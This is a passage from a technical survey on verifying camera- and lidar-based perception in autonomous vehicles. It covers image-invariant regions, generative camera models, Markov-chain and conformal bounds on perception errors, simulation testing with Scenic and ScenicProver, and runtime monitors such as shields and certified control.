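A camera records whole pixels, so a small enough movement may not change the image. If the car ahead is 1.8 m wide, its width rounds to 36 pixels at every gap from 49.3 m to 50.7 m. Mitra and colleagues describe a method based on this effect. Engineers build a scene out of triangles in a 3-D design program and specify the camera separately, which makes the scene easier to change. Software then splits the possible camera positions into "image-invariant regions". The camera records the same image from every position in a region.

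Each region has only one image, so the software can run the network on it and apply the resulting command to every position in the region. This step does not need a network verifier, and the size of the network hardly matters.

The difficulty is that a realistic scene has too many regions. A real outline has many edges, and each moves into the next pixel at a slightly different position, so the regions are far smaller than the 1.4 m in the example. The method proved some synthetic road scenes safe and found failures in others. The largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour even with an approximation to speed up the method. A detailed 3-D model of a single car can have many thousands of edges.

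These results apply to every image that the modelled camera can take of the designed scene. The model does not include random variation in light or sensor noise, and the results include no measure of how well the scene matches a real road.

A later version scales substantially better by using interval images, which specify a minimum and maximum value for each pixel. One interval image can cover many camera positions, but it also includes images that no position would produce. If the proof fails because of these extra images, the software splits the positions into smaller groups and tries again.

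A network verifier can also take interval images as input. One VNN-COMP problem set, MetaRoom, uses pixel ranges calculated from detailed 3-D scans of rooms. The camera moves in these problems are as small as 0.01 mm or 0.00025°. The following car travels 2 m between images, 200,000 times as far as the 0.01 mm move, so a proof for the car would have to combine a huge number of such ranges.

### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

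Neural rendering can replace hand-built scenes with reconstructions of real places. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses Gaussian splats, which represent a scene as a cloud of soft, coloured blobs fitted to photographs. For a set of camera positions, the method calculates lower and upper bounds on every pixel of the rendered image. These bounds can support the claim, for example, that no object is visible while the camera turns through a given angle.

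Reconstructing the scene from real photographs brings the images closer to reality. But the bounds apply to the renderer's output, so if the reconstruction blurs a distant car or leaves out a thin pole, every bound can hold for the rendered scene but fail on the road. A reconstruction also shows the place as it was when it was photographed, so covering a wet evening would require new photographs or a model of how rain changes the scene.

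Mitra and colleagues describe another use of neural rendering. A neural radiance field, which is a network that stores a 3-D scene, predicts what the camera will see one step ahead, and a control barrier function checks the predicted image before the vehicle moves. As future work, the method's developers proposed reducing the computing time and including a bound on the reconstruction error in the barrier function.

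### Images drawn by a generative network

Engineers can train a network to generate the images a camera would capture, instead of modelling light and surfaces. Katz and colleagues did this in 2021 for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. They collected 10,000 flight simulator images from one 200 m stretch of runway and reduced each to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They then trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from the training images.

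The generator's inputs were the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers for other variation in the image, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Katz and colleagues trained a smaller ReLU network to imitate the generator and connected it to the controller. The combined network took four numbers as input instead of 128 pixels.

They divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angle that any generated image could cause, and from these they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. The results were:

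- The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, if its heading is reasonably close to the runway's direction.
- If it starts within 10° of that direction, it reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 s and stays there.
- For some positions near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, the analysis is inconclusive.

These results hold only for images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator often produced faulty images near the limits. This excludes unrealistic images, but it may also exclude some realistic ones.

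This was the only one of the three 2018–2022 approaches to images that measured what the model leaves out. For each training image, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance to the closest image the generator could produce, where turning one white pixel black counts as a distance of 1. The generator's recall is the share of training images within a chosen distance. Recall was useful for comparing generators, and it was clearly worse for one trained differently, which produced almost only images of the gaps between the centre line's dashes.

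But the training images came from the simulator, so recall measures the gap between two kinds of artificial image. The proof also does not strictly cover even the training images, because the generator is unlikely to reproduce any of them exactly. A further proof, of local robustness, could cover them by showing that the controller reacts almost identically to all images within a certain distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues left this for future work, along with other weather and times of day.

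Santa Cruz and Shoukry object to learned camera models because researchers test them only on samples. Katz and colleagues argue that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric formula. For road traffic, Katz and colleagues' argument is stronger, since nobody can write down the geometry of every van and shadow. But a learned model may still fail to generate the very images that confuse the network.

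### From the taxiway to the car ahead

Later work has mostly improved the analysis of generated images. In the taxiing study, the calculated set of reachable states grows too large because every time step adds approximation. Cai, Fan and Bak reduced this growth in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) by joining several steps into one large network. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak extended the analysis to continuous time in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024). They still found no established method for modelling the range of images a vehicle might meet in the real world.

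One VNN-COMP problem set resembles the example of the following car. Its generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, in images of up to 64 × 64 pixels, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must show that the estimate stays within a slightly wider range than the chosen distance. This is the condition |estimated gap − true gap| ≤ r, checked for every image in a set. However, the second network was also the discriminator in the generator's training, so agreement between the two is weak evidence about a separate perception network trained on real images.

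Mitra and colleagues describe work on small racing cars that starts with a model of perfect perception and adds noise learned from real-world recordings. The guarantee is only as good as the noise model, and the developers planned to add a statistical bound on that model's error.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of the gap to real images. A generator that draws the lead car three pixels too narrow can mislead the network by 5 m, while a wrongly drawn cloud may change thousands of pixels without affecting the estimate. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) therefore trains its camera model to produce the same commands as the real camera, even if the images look different. With ŝ for the camera model, and the other symbols as before, the training minimises the average over all states x of

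‖ g(h(ŝ(x))) − g(h(s(x))) ‖

This measures the error where it affects the vehicle. However, a low average can hide a large error in a few states, and retraining the network would change the commands the model has to match. The formula also assigns one image to each state, so it leaves out the weather and lighting, which the closed-loop equation includes as e.

For the proof to apply to the real camera, engineers would need a limit on how much the estimate changes when a real image replaces the generated one, and that limit would have to hold for every state and condition. Suppose a verifier proves that the estimated gap is never off by more than 4 m on generated images. If switching to the real image never shifts the estimate by more than 1 m, the error on the road is at most 5 m. Engineers can test the 1 m limit by comparing generated images with recorded ones, but this again checks only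 a sample of cases and doesn't prove the limit.

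## Estimating the probability of leaving the envelope

Engineers can check a perception system only on a sample of cases, but they can use that sample to estimate how often the vehicle will leave its envelope. They can then claim, for example, that the following car gets too close in at most one drive in a thousand, rather than that it never does. There are three main ways to support such a claim: build a probabilistic model of the closed loop from measured error rates, put a statistical bound on the errors and compute the worst outcome they could cause, or run the vehicle many times in simulation and count the failures.

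### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

A confusion matrix records how often a network outputs each class for each true class. Dividing each count by the total for its true class gives the probability of that output for that true class. If a detector finds the car ahead in 900 of 1,000 labelled images and classifies the lane as empty in the other 100, its miss probability is 10%.

Suppose the following car drives at 20 m/s with a gap of 53.2 m. By the RSS formula, this gap covers a response time of 0.9 s, which is the usual 0.5 s plus 0.4 s of late detection. At ten images a second, four misses in a row use up the allowance and a fifth exceeds it. A Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one, can describe this with six states, numbered by how many images in a row the network has just missed:

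- From states 0 to 4, the chain moves up one state with probability 0.1 and returns to state 0 with probability 0.9.
- State 5 is a failure, and the chain stays there.

The probability of missing five given images in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. An hour of following produces 36,000 images, so the chain has about a 28% chance of reaching state 5 during that hour. A run of misses does harm only if the lead car brakes hard at the time, so a complete model would also include the positions and speeds of both cars. Such a model has too many states to solve by hand, but probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can compute the chance of failure.

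Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray developed this method in papers of 2021 and 2023, on which the thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* builds. Their example is a car that approaches a crosswalk. It must stop just before the crosswalk if a pedestrian is waiting there, and must not stop otherwise. At each step, the controller acts on the class that the detector reports. With x for the true class, y for the reported class and CM for the confusion matrix, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

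Pr(s, s′) = the sum of CM(y, x) over every report y that makes the controller move the car from s to s′

Maximising recall, as is usually advised, can lower the calculated probability of meeting the whole requirement. A detector tuned to miss fewer pedestrians also reports more pedestrians who are not there, which makes the car stop unnecessarily, and this requirement forbids such stops.

### Matrices that depend on distance

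A single matrix treats an object 5 m away like one 45 m away. Badithela and colleagues therefore made a separate matrix for every 10 m of distance. They used PointPillars, a detector that works from lidar alone, on the public dataset nuScenes. Their counts give the following shares of missed objects:

| Distance | Vehicles and other obstacles missed | Pedestrians missed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 621 of 6,329 (10%) | 1,002 of 2,907 (34%) |
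| 11 to 20 m | 1,949 of 14,442 (13%) | 2,734 of 8,222 (33%) |
| 21 to 30 m | 3,647 of 16,857 (22%) | 2,406 of 6,887 (35%) |
| 31 to 40 m | 4,358 of 15,410 (28%) | 1,824 of 5,484 (33%) |
| 41 to 50 m | 4,346 of 11,327 (38%) | None labelled |

These figures include objects in every direction, many of them irrelevant to the car's path, but they show how much the choice of matrix matters. Increasing the miss probability from 10% to 38% raises the chance of five independent misses in a row from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 120.

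Counting every object separately can also make the result too pessimistic. A car that stops for a group of pedestrians needs only to detect that somebody is there. Badithela and colleagues therefore replaced the classes with statements such as "there is a pedestrian". But if this statement covers the whole ring between two distances, a report counts as correct even when the car detects a pedestrian behind it and misses one in front. They corrected this by dividing each ring into patches about as wide as a car. Within 10 m, the share of correct reports for places with only pedestrians then fell from 72% to 65%.

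The method also works in reverse, deriving a required detection rate from a required probability of safe behaviour. In one example, the car had to stop correctly for a pedestrian with a probability of at least 0.99·(1 − 0.1·d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, from 1 to 10 units. The contract tool PACTI converted this into a minimum detection rate of 1.02 − 0.063·d, with a floor of 0.6. The detector must therefore find 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 but only about 70% at 5. The stopping requirement is lenient, since its minimum probability falls to zero at a distance of 10.

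The results for the real detector were far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that people often expect of safety-critical systems. Badithela and colleagues attribute this partly to using a single sensor and partly to the lack of tracking. Real driving software tracks objects across frames, so missing an object in one frame need not change the car's plan.

### Intervals instead of single probabilities

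Suppose the detector misses the car ahead in 20 of 200 images. The Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates an exact confidence interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval from 6.2% to 15.0%. Across that interval, the chance of five independent misses in a row ranges from about 1 in a million to 1 in 13,000. Mitra and colleagues describe an aircraft-taxiing study that added such intervals to the Markov model for this reason.

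The intervals account for the size of the sample but not for a change of surroundings after the measurements. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, address both problems:

1. Divide the vehicle's states into cells, place the vehicle in each cell many times, and record what perception estimates.
2. Calculate an interval for the probability of each estimate in each cell.
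3. Use the known controller and dynamics to find every cell the vehicle could reach next.
4. Let PRISM find the lowest probability of success that any combination of probabilities within the intervals allows.
5. Collect labelled data in the deployment environment and calculate how probable it is that the error rates there also lie within the intervals.

The last step uses Bayesian inference. It starts by treating all possible sets of error rates in a cell as equally likely, then updates this distribution with the new counts. The software draws many sets of error rates from the updated distribution and calculates what share falls within the intervals. If this share is 1 − γ and PRISM's lower bound is 1 − β, then with confidence 1 − γ, the vehicle succeeds in the new environment with a probability of at least 1 − β.

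Wider intervals are more likely to cover a new environment, but they also include worse cases, which lowers the probability of success that PRISM can guarantee.

Peper and colleagues tried the method on a simulated agent that steers towards a waypoint whose position it can only estimate. They divided the map into 576 cells and took 200 estimates in each. In the original environment, the model's guaranteed success rate was only 58%, although the agent succeeded in every test run. The confidence was between 65% and 78% for four fresh datasets from that environment. It was zero for all ten environments with a large constant error in the estimates, where the agent succeeded in at most 50% of runs.

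The separation is clear, but only between the original environment and severe changes. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments lay outside the model. An assessor would worry most about these smaller shifts, since a severe change is easy to notice without a formal test.

The reported confidences are also medians over the cells, whereas the theorem covers the most conservative version of the method. The median can be good even if the fit is poor in nearly half the cells, and these could be the ones closest to a collision. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with few new data points give very low confidences even when the environment has not changed.

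The guarantee also depends on the grid. In a separate comparison, the guaranteed success rate of the same kind of agent was 3.6% with cells 1 unit wide and 99.98% with cells half as wide. A low figure may therefore be due to a coarse grid rather than a dangerous vehicle. Finer grids soon become too large to check, which Peper and colleagues consider the method's most obvious limitation.

In their second study, a network estimated a car's position from noisy images in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to gain momentum to climb a hill. The two guarantees they report, both 99.91%, are for a car that is already well up the hill and at or near its top speed.

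### Five misses in a row

The figure of 1 in 100,000 for five misses in a row is correct only if every image is a fresh draw. Suppose instead that the detector always misses the car ahead in 1% of scenes, such as those with a muddy trailer at dusk. In all other scenes it misses 9.1% of images at random. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but the probability of five misses in a row is

0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.091⁵ ≈ 0.01

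This is 1 in 100, a thousand times the earlier figure. Both detectors have the same confusion matrix, so engineers cannot tell them apart by testing more single images.

Persistent errors are more realistic than independent ones. The following car moves only 2 m between images, so whatever hides the lead car in one image probably hides it in the next. A detector with independent errors would be very unlikely to produce the 16-second miss that Kaul and colleagues found in a public dataset.

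The Markov models above do not represent errors that persist from one step to the next. In Badithela and colleagues' chain, each observation is independent of earlier errors. Peper and colleagues' model redraws the environmental conditions at each step, so fog can disappear between one image and the next. Confidence intervals do not solve the problem either. An interval from 6.2% to 15.0% allows for uncertainty about the average miss rate, but in a scene where the detector always fails, the miss rate is 100%.

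Tracking helps with scattered misses because the software can maintain its estimate of an object through a short gap in detections, but only if the detector has already found that object.

One remedy is to include the type of scene in the Markov chain and keep it fixed for the whole drive. In the example, the chain would choose a difficult scene with probability 0.01 and an ordinary one with probability 0.99, and the model checker would return the correct 1%. But this requires engineers to know which types of scene exist and how common they are, and nobody may well have thought of a type that the detector always misses. Another remedy is to collect whole drives instead of single images and give each drive one score, so that correlations within a drive no longer matter.

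### A bound from 999 errors

Conformal prediction turns a set of measured errors into a bound for the next one. Engineers run the perception system on N labelled cases, known as the calibration set, and sort the errors by size. For a permitted risk α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (N + 1)·(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 errors and a risk of 1%, k is 1,000 · 0.99 = 990. If the 990th smallest error in the estimated gap is 5 m, the probability that the next error exceeds 5 m is at most 1%.

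The reasoning requires no model of the network. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 999 old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the errors are sorted from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 99% probability of being among the first 990, in which case it is no larger than the 990th smallest of the old errors.

The condition that nothing distinguishes the new case is called exchangeability. Formally, every ordering of the 1,000 cases must be equally likely. Cases drawn independently from the same conditions are exchangeable, but a winter drive is not exchangeable with calibration data collected only in summer.

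The 1% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For nine out of ten sets of 999 independent cases, the true risk lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%.

### Bounding a whole drive

The following car needs an error bound that holds throughout a drive, and it takes 100 images in ten seconds. The simplest approach is to bound the error separately at each of the 100 steps and divide the total risk of 1% equally among them, which allows each step a risk of 0.01%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these bounds fails is then at most 1%, however the errors are correlated.

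Each step then has a risk of 0.01%, so k is (N + 1) · 0.9999. The calibration set must contain at least k drives, so N must be at least 9,999. With exactly 9,999 drives, the bound at each step is the largest error that occurred at that step in any of them. A smaller calibration set gives no finite bound.

Scoring each drive by its largest error requires less data. The 990th smallest of 999 such scores bounds the error at all 100 steps of a new drive, with a 1% risk that the error exceeds the bound at one or more steps. The errors within a drive may be correlated in any way, because each drive contributes only one number.

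This version also exposes scenes that the detector always misses. If engineers count a miss as an infinite error, ten drives with a missed car among the 999 make the 990th smallest score infinite. The method then gives no usable bound, as it should for a detector that fails in 1% of scenes.

If the bound is finite, it can go into the error budget. With a bound of 5 m and speeds known exactly, the following car at 20 m/s has to keep a measured gap of 45.4 m instead of 40.4 m. At least 99% of ten-second drives will then have no error larger than the budget allows. The remaining risk of up to 1% is still high for a road vehicle, because an hour of driving contains 360 such periods. To limit the risk to 1% per hour with the union bound, engineers would need at least 35,999 calibration drives.

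### Bounds that depend on the state

A single bound for the whole drive has to cover the places where perception is worst, so it is needlessly large everywhere else. Earlier work reduced this waste by allowing the bound to vary over time. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, argue that the size of an error often depends more on the vehicle's state than on the time. A camera image may blur at high speed, for example, whenever the vehicle reaches that speed. Their method has four steps:

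1. A search program divides the states into box-shaped regions and shares the total risk among them. It looks for a division that gives small bounds, especially early in a drive and in regions that the vehicle visits often.
2. On a separate set of drives, conformal prediction bounds the largest error that occurs while the vehicle is in each region.
3. By the union bound, all the regional bounds hold throughout a drive with the required probability.
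4. The program Verisig calculates every state the vehicle could reach if the errors stay within these bounds.

The separate set of drives in step 2 is essential because if engineers chose the regions to make the errors look small and then calibrated on the same drives, the new drive would no longer be exchangeable with the old ones.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, with blurred images, and on a simulated racing car at one-tenth scale that turns a corner using lidar. Both studies used 2,000 drives to set the bounds and 2,000 to test them, with a permitted risk of 5%. The table compares the versions with the smallest reachable sets:

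| | Mountain Car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a drive | 90 steps | 50 steps |
| Number of regions | 7 | 9 |
| Total size of the reachable sets, state-based bounds | 4.360 | 2.456 m² |
| Total size of the reachable sets, time-based bounds | 5.508 | 2.469 m² |
| Test drives within the state-based bounds | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Test drives within the time-based bounds | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Computing time, state-based | 256 hours | 213 hours |
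| Computing time, time-based | 48 hours | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the reachable sets shrank by about a fifth, but the calculation took five times as long because the sets kept crossing the boundaries between regions. The racing car's sets hardly shrank. Most of its errors occur near the corner, which every drive reaches at roughly the same time, so a time-based bound may work nearly as well there. The state-based analysis still guaranteed a slightly larger distance from the wall, 20.95 cm instead of 19.82 cm.

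The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so an uncertain estimate can split the calculation into two branches at every step. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to keep the number manageable. Raising the limit from 25 branches to 100 increased the guaranteed distance from the wall from 9 cm to the full 20.95 cm, but the analysis took 109 hours instead of 49.

The calibration drives included blurred images but the network's training data did not, so Geng and colleagues describe the blur as a realistic change of conditions. Because the blur was present during calibration, the results show that conformal prediction can measure how large a network's errors are on unfamiliar images, but not that the bound still holds if conditions change after calibration. A new controller can also invalidate the bound, since it may take the vehicle through different states and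 so change the errors. Engineers would have to record new drives with it.

### Sampling and searching in simulation

The third method, statistical model checking, needs no separate model of perception errors. Engineers run the complete software in a simulator, in scenarios drawn at random, and count how often the vehicle leaves its envelope. The count includes the effect of any errors that persist from one simulated image to the next.

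The scenarios must come from a defined distribution, because a failure rate is undefined without one. Scenic is a programming language for writing such distributions. A Scenic program for the following car could place the lead car 45 to 80 m ahead, make it rain in a fifth of the scenes and have the lead car brake at a random moment. Each run draws a new distance, weather condition and braking time.

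If n independent runs produce no failure, then with confidence c the probability of failure is at most

1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

If none of 1,000 runs fails, engineers can be 99.9% confident that the probability of leaving the envelope in a run is at most 0.69%. To get this bound below one in a million at the same confidence, they would need about 6.9 million runs without a failure. At ten seconds each, that is more than two years of simulated driving. Any failure would increase the number of runs needed.

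Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures, but a developer can search for them with the toolkit VerifAI. Because a search deliberately chooses dangerous cases, the share that fail does not estimate the failure rate on the road. A search that finds no failures does not put an upper bound on that rate either. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) note in *ScenicProver* that searching for counterexamples is useful but gives no probabilistic guarantee. A developer can sensibly use both methods, first searching to find and repair faults, then drawing fresh random scenarios to estimate the repaired system's failure rate.

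### Combining tests with proofs

Testing the whole vehicle ignores what engineers already know about its parts, and any change to the software invalidates the tests. The ScenicProver tool keeps a separate contract for each component and combines different kinds of evidence for these contracts. A contract can rest on simulated runs, a proof checked by the proof assistant Lean, or an explicit assumption such as a manufacturer's specification.

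If one contract holds with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. This is the union bound again, so it remains valid even if the two components tend to fail together. Vin and colleagues also multiply the confidences in the two figures, which assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. With so few pieces, the assumption matters little. Two results at 99.9% confidence give at least 99.8% together without assuming independence, because the two 0.1% chances of error add up to at most 0.2%.

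Their main example is an emergency braking system with three distance sensors:

- The radar is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough.
- The laser is accurate if there is no rain or snow.
- The camera has no guarantee.

The software uses the median of the three readings. If two of the readings are within a given distance of the truth, the median is too, whatever the third reading is. This proof replaces testing in the 35% of scenes where the radar and the laser both meet their conditions, so all the simulated runs can go to the other 65%.

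After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing without the sensor specifications for the same time gave a bound of 91.55% at the same confidence level. Part of the gap between 94.59% and 100% comes from an assumption that full braking slows the car as specified with a probability of at least 99%. By the rule above, the bound for perception alone must have been about 95.6%.

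The second example was a drone flying along a wall in wind. The proof covered 53% of the scenes, and the guaranteed success rate rose from 99.61% to 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure rate therefore fell by half, about what one would expect when half the scenes need no simulation.

These gains depend on the sensor specifications. If spray from a lorry disturbs both the radar and the laser in conditions that the manufacturers rated as safe, the proof is still valid but its assumption is false. The examples also contain no perception network. Each simulated sensor adds random errors to the true distance or position, and the camera's errors are small and well-behaved. Vin and colleagues therefore show how to combine evidence, but not how much evidence a real camera would provide.

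One practical advantage does apply to real networks, since engineers who retrain one have to repeat only the tests for the contracts that involve it. The proofs can also become quicker to write. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the Lean proofs for the braking system by hand, while the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone in minutes. Lean checks every proof regardless of who wrote it.

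### What each probability assumes

The methods can give very different probabilities for the same vehicle because each relies on different assumptions:

| Method | One example is | Main assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain from a confusion matrix | A labelled image | Images are representative, and errors are independent from one image to the next | The detector always misses some scenes |
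| Interval model with a check of the new environment | A labelled estimate in one cell | The same, except that new data test whether the error rates still apply | Errors persist, or the model fits badly in a few dangerous cells |
| Conformal bound for whole drives | A drive | New drives are exchangeable with the calibration drives | The season, the town or the controller changes |
| Statistical testing in simulation | A simulated run | The scenarios match real driving, and the simulator reproduces whatever affects perception | The simulator leaves out a condition that causes errors |
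| ScenicProver | A run, a proof or an assumption | The same as for simulation, and the assumed specifications hold | A sensor is worse than its specification |

All of these estimates need representative data, however large the sample. Mitra and colleagues stress that the data behind a confusion matrix must reflect the conditions in which the system will operate. If 1% of real driving takes place in fog and the dataset contains none, the calculated probability does not cover that 1%.

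Independence is the easiest assumption to check, because recorded video shows how long misses last. If a detector misses an object in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, only one in ten runs of misses should last longer than a single image. If the runs are much longer, engineers should not multiply the per-image miss probabilities.

Exchangeability is harder to check because it concerns drives that have not happened yet. A test like the one by Peper and colleagues can show that conditions have already changed, but it needs labelled data from the new conditions. The conformal shield, a related method, applies a conformal bound while the vehicle is moving and also depends on exchangeability.

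A faithful simulator must generate scenarios in the right proportions, and its images must cause the same perception errors as real ones. Engineers can correct the proportions by changing the Scenic program. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantees are sound for the simulated system and leave the difference from reality to future work. If 1% of real driving involves conditions that the simulator cannot reproduce, the real failure rate could still be 1% after any number of successful simulated runs.

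Engineers could measure part of this difference by applying Peper and colleagues' method with the simulator as the original environment and the road as the new one. They would need enough real images with ground truth from an instrumented vehicle to fill the cells where an error would be dangerous. These images would be difficult to collect because test drivers try hardest to avoid those situations.

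## Monitoring perception while the vehicle drives

A perception contract lists the acceptable estimates for each true state, but a vehicle on the road has only the estimate. When a car following another measures a gap of 55 m, that estimate may be acceptable if the true gap is 52 m but not if it is 45 m, and nothing on board shows which gap is the true one.

### Reading a contract backwards

Engineers can get around this by reversing the contract. The preimage of an estimate y is the set of all true states for which the contract accepts y:

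M⁻¹(y) = { x : y is in M(x) }

Suppose the contract accepts any estimate within 10% of the true gap. If the network conforms to the contract, a reading of 55 m means the true gap is between 50 m and 61.1 m, so the car acts on the most dangerous value, 50 m. The minimum gap behind a lead car at 15 m/s is 51.3 m, so the car starts its proper response.

This works only if the contract is tight. The contract for the simplified following car accepted any estimate when the true gap was at least 28 m, so any reading, even 60 m, could come from a gap of 28 m. That car's controller brakes below 30 m, so it would brake at every reading. Missed cars cause a similar problem. If the network can overlook a car 30 m ahead in fog, the preimage of "no car ahead" includes a car at 30 m, and the follower has to drive as if one were always there.

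Miao and colleagues applied the idea to their simulated cruise control. They trained a Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of one, on about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states. During a drive, the network generates true states that could have produced the current estimate. The system uses a risk score to select the state closest to a collision or a lane departure, and the normal controller acts as if that were the true state. They proved that the car stays in its envelope if the generated states always include the true one and any command that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others.

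The tests combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them, but with the real networks it was safe only in the nine with clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and drives in those 33 took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. The delay was about the same in clear weather, where the car was already safe without the correction.

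Only 91.2% of the test data conformed, so some of the 33 rescued drives probably included preimages without the true state, as the 12 failures did. The choice of controller also mattered. After correction, one controller was safe in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios, another in 12 of 15 and the third in 6 of 15. The three differed only in steering.

The second condition of the proof is also hardest to meet for steering. For the gap, the shortest possible value is clearly the riskiest, and braking is right for the longer ones too. But cars near the left and right edges of the lane are equally at risk and need opposite corrections, so no single state can represent a preimage that contains both.

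A vehicle can also respond to a large preimage by taking another measurement. *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) tested this on a real drone that had to find a landing pad by camera. The learned contract turns each estimate into an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. If the ellipsoid is too large, the drone flies closer and measures again. It landed safely in all 10 runs, while the same procedure without the learned contract failed in 9. The camera software located a printed marker, which is far easier than recognising a car.

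The drone study also shows how quickly a learned contract can become outdated. The ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements under the camera settings used in training. When Sun and colleagues delayed the camera images more by enlarging a software buffer, the share rose in steps to 11.05%. A second measurement also may be no better than the first. A drone can hover while it tries again, but the following car moves 2 m closer to any obstacle with every image.

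### Shields for sets of possible states

A shield filters out unsafe actions. It can handle the steering problem because it doesn't need a single riskiest state. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, the shield receives a conformal prediction set of possible states for each image and allows only actions that are safe enough in all of them.

The case study was a simulated robot standing in for a taxiing aircraft, with five possible offsets from the centre line, three headings and three actions: left, right and straight on. If the set contains positions near both edges, the shield may block all three actions, leaving the aircraft *stuck*. Raising the required coverage from 95% to 99% or more made the sets larger. The aircraft then left the taxiway or turned too far less often, but it got stuck far more often. Part of the apparent gain in safety came from runs that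 ended before either failure could occur. At 95% coverage, the shield completed more runs than one that assumed perfect perception, but about one set in 20 may omit the true state, or 1.5 sets in a run of 30 steps.

The study left open what a stuck aircraft should do. It also did not establish the intended safety guarantee for single actions. The calibration images came from random positions on the taxiway, whereas a shielded aircraft visits some positions more often than others, so the two sets of images are not exchangeable. Even with perfect perception, the guarantee for a whole run is weak. If each allowed action may carry a risk of up to λ, the chance of failure within n steps is at most

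1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

provided the aircraft never gets stuck. With the strictest value tested, λ = 0.1, and 30 steps, this bound is 96%.

### Two controllers that share one perception system

Both methods still start from the network's own output. Neither will correct an error that is unlike anything in the data used to learn the preimage or calibrate the set. Safety engineers traditionally protect a complex system with a simpler one beside it, as in the simplex architecture. The Boeing 777, for example, has a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

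For a car, this arrangement often protects the wrong component. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that a standard simplex design provides a simple counterpart only for the controller, and that both controllers receive the same interpreted sensor data. When the network reads an unsafe gap of 50 m as 55 m, the decision module wrongly leaves the advanced controller in charge, even if the module's code has been proved correct.

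One remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues argue that such a monitor must meet three conflicting requirements: it must be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. In falling snow, a monitor that brakes whenever a few laser points are close will stop for snowflakes, but one that ignores small groups of points may miss a motorcycle. An algorithm that reliably distinguishes snowflakes from motorcycles may be too complex to verify.

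### Evidence that a small program can check

Jackson and colleagues' alternative, certified control, leaves the interpretation to the main system but requires it to submit a certificate for each proposed action. The certificate contains the action, the sensor readings that support it, and an explanation of what they show. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so faulty software can select readings but not invent them. A small monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action or substitutes a safer one if the check fails.

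To show that the lane ahead is clear, the main system selects lidar points and the monitor checks three things:

1. Distance: no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
2. Spread: the points reach both sides of the lane, and its top and bottom.
3. Density: no gap between neighbouring points exceeds a fixed limit.

A laser beam that returns from a distant point has passed through empty space to get there. If the beams are dense enough, no obstacle wider and taller than the gaps between them can be within the stopping distance. The main system can leave out points that hit snowflakes because the remaining points still cover the lane. If it wrongly leaves out those that hit a fallen branch, the missing points leave a hole and the density check fails. Jackson and colleagues confirmed both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches.

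The monitor had 32 lines of code, all verified by hand. The controller functions that produced the certificate had 2,162, all but 98 of them from two general-purpose libraries. Counting the libraries is fair, since anyone verifying the controller would have to verify them too, but the ratio depends heavily on which libraries a developer uses. The monitor's advantage would be much larger if the controller included a neural network.

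The check is safe but crude. It can miss a thin pole that stands between the points, and it does not distinguish a paper bag from a rock. A bug in the main system can also cause a needless intervention by producing a bad certificate for a safe action. A more basic problem is that the following car needs 65.4 m to stop from 20 m/s, so a lead car 45 m ahead would fail the distance check even though the gap is safe.

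*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, extends the certificate to moving traffic. The certificate groups the lidar points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The monitor checks that the points in each object are close together and move alike, that the points cover the space ahead, and that points labelled as road are at ground height. It also compares each object's distance with a stopping distance that takes the object's speed into account. In a simulation based on the Tempe crash, the monitor flagged a crossing bicycle as too close. The density check can raise a false alarm when a surface is almost parallel to the laser beam, because neighbouring points on the surface are then far apart. The monitor did not yet account for sensor noise, which would probably cause more false alarms.

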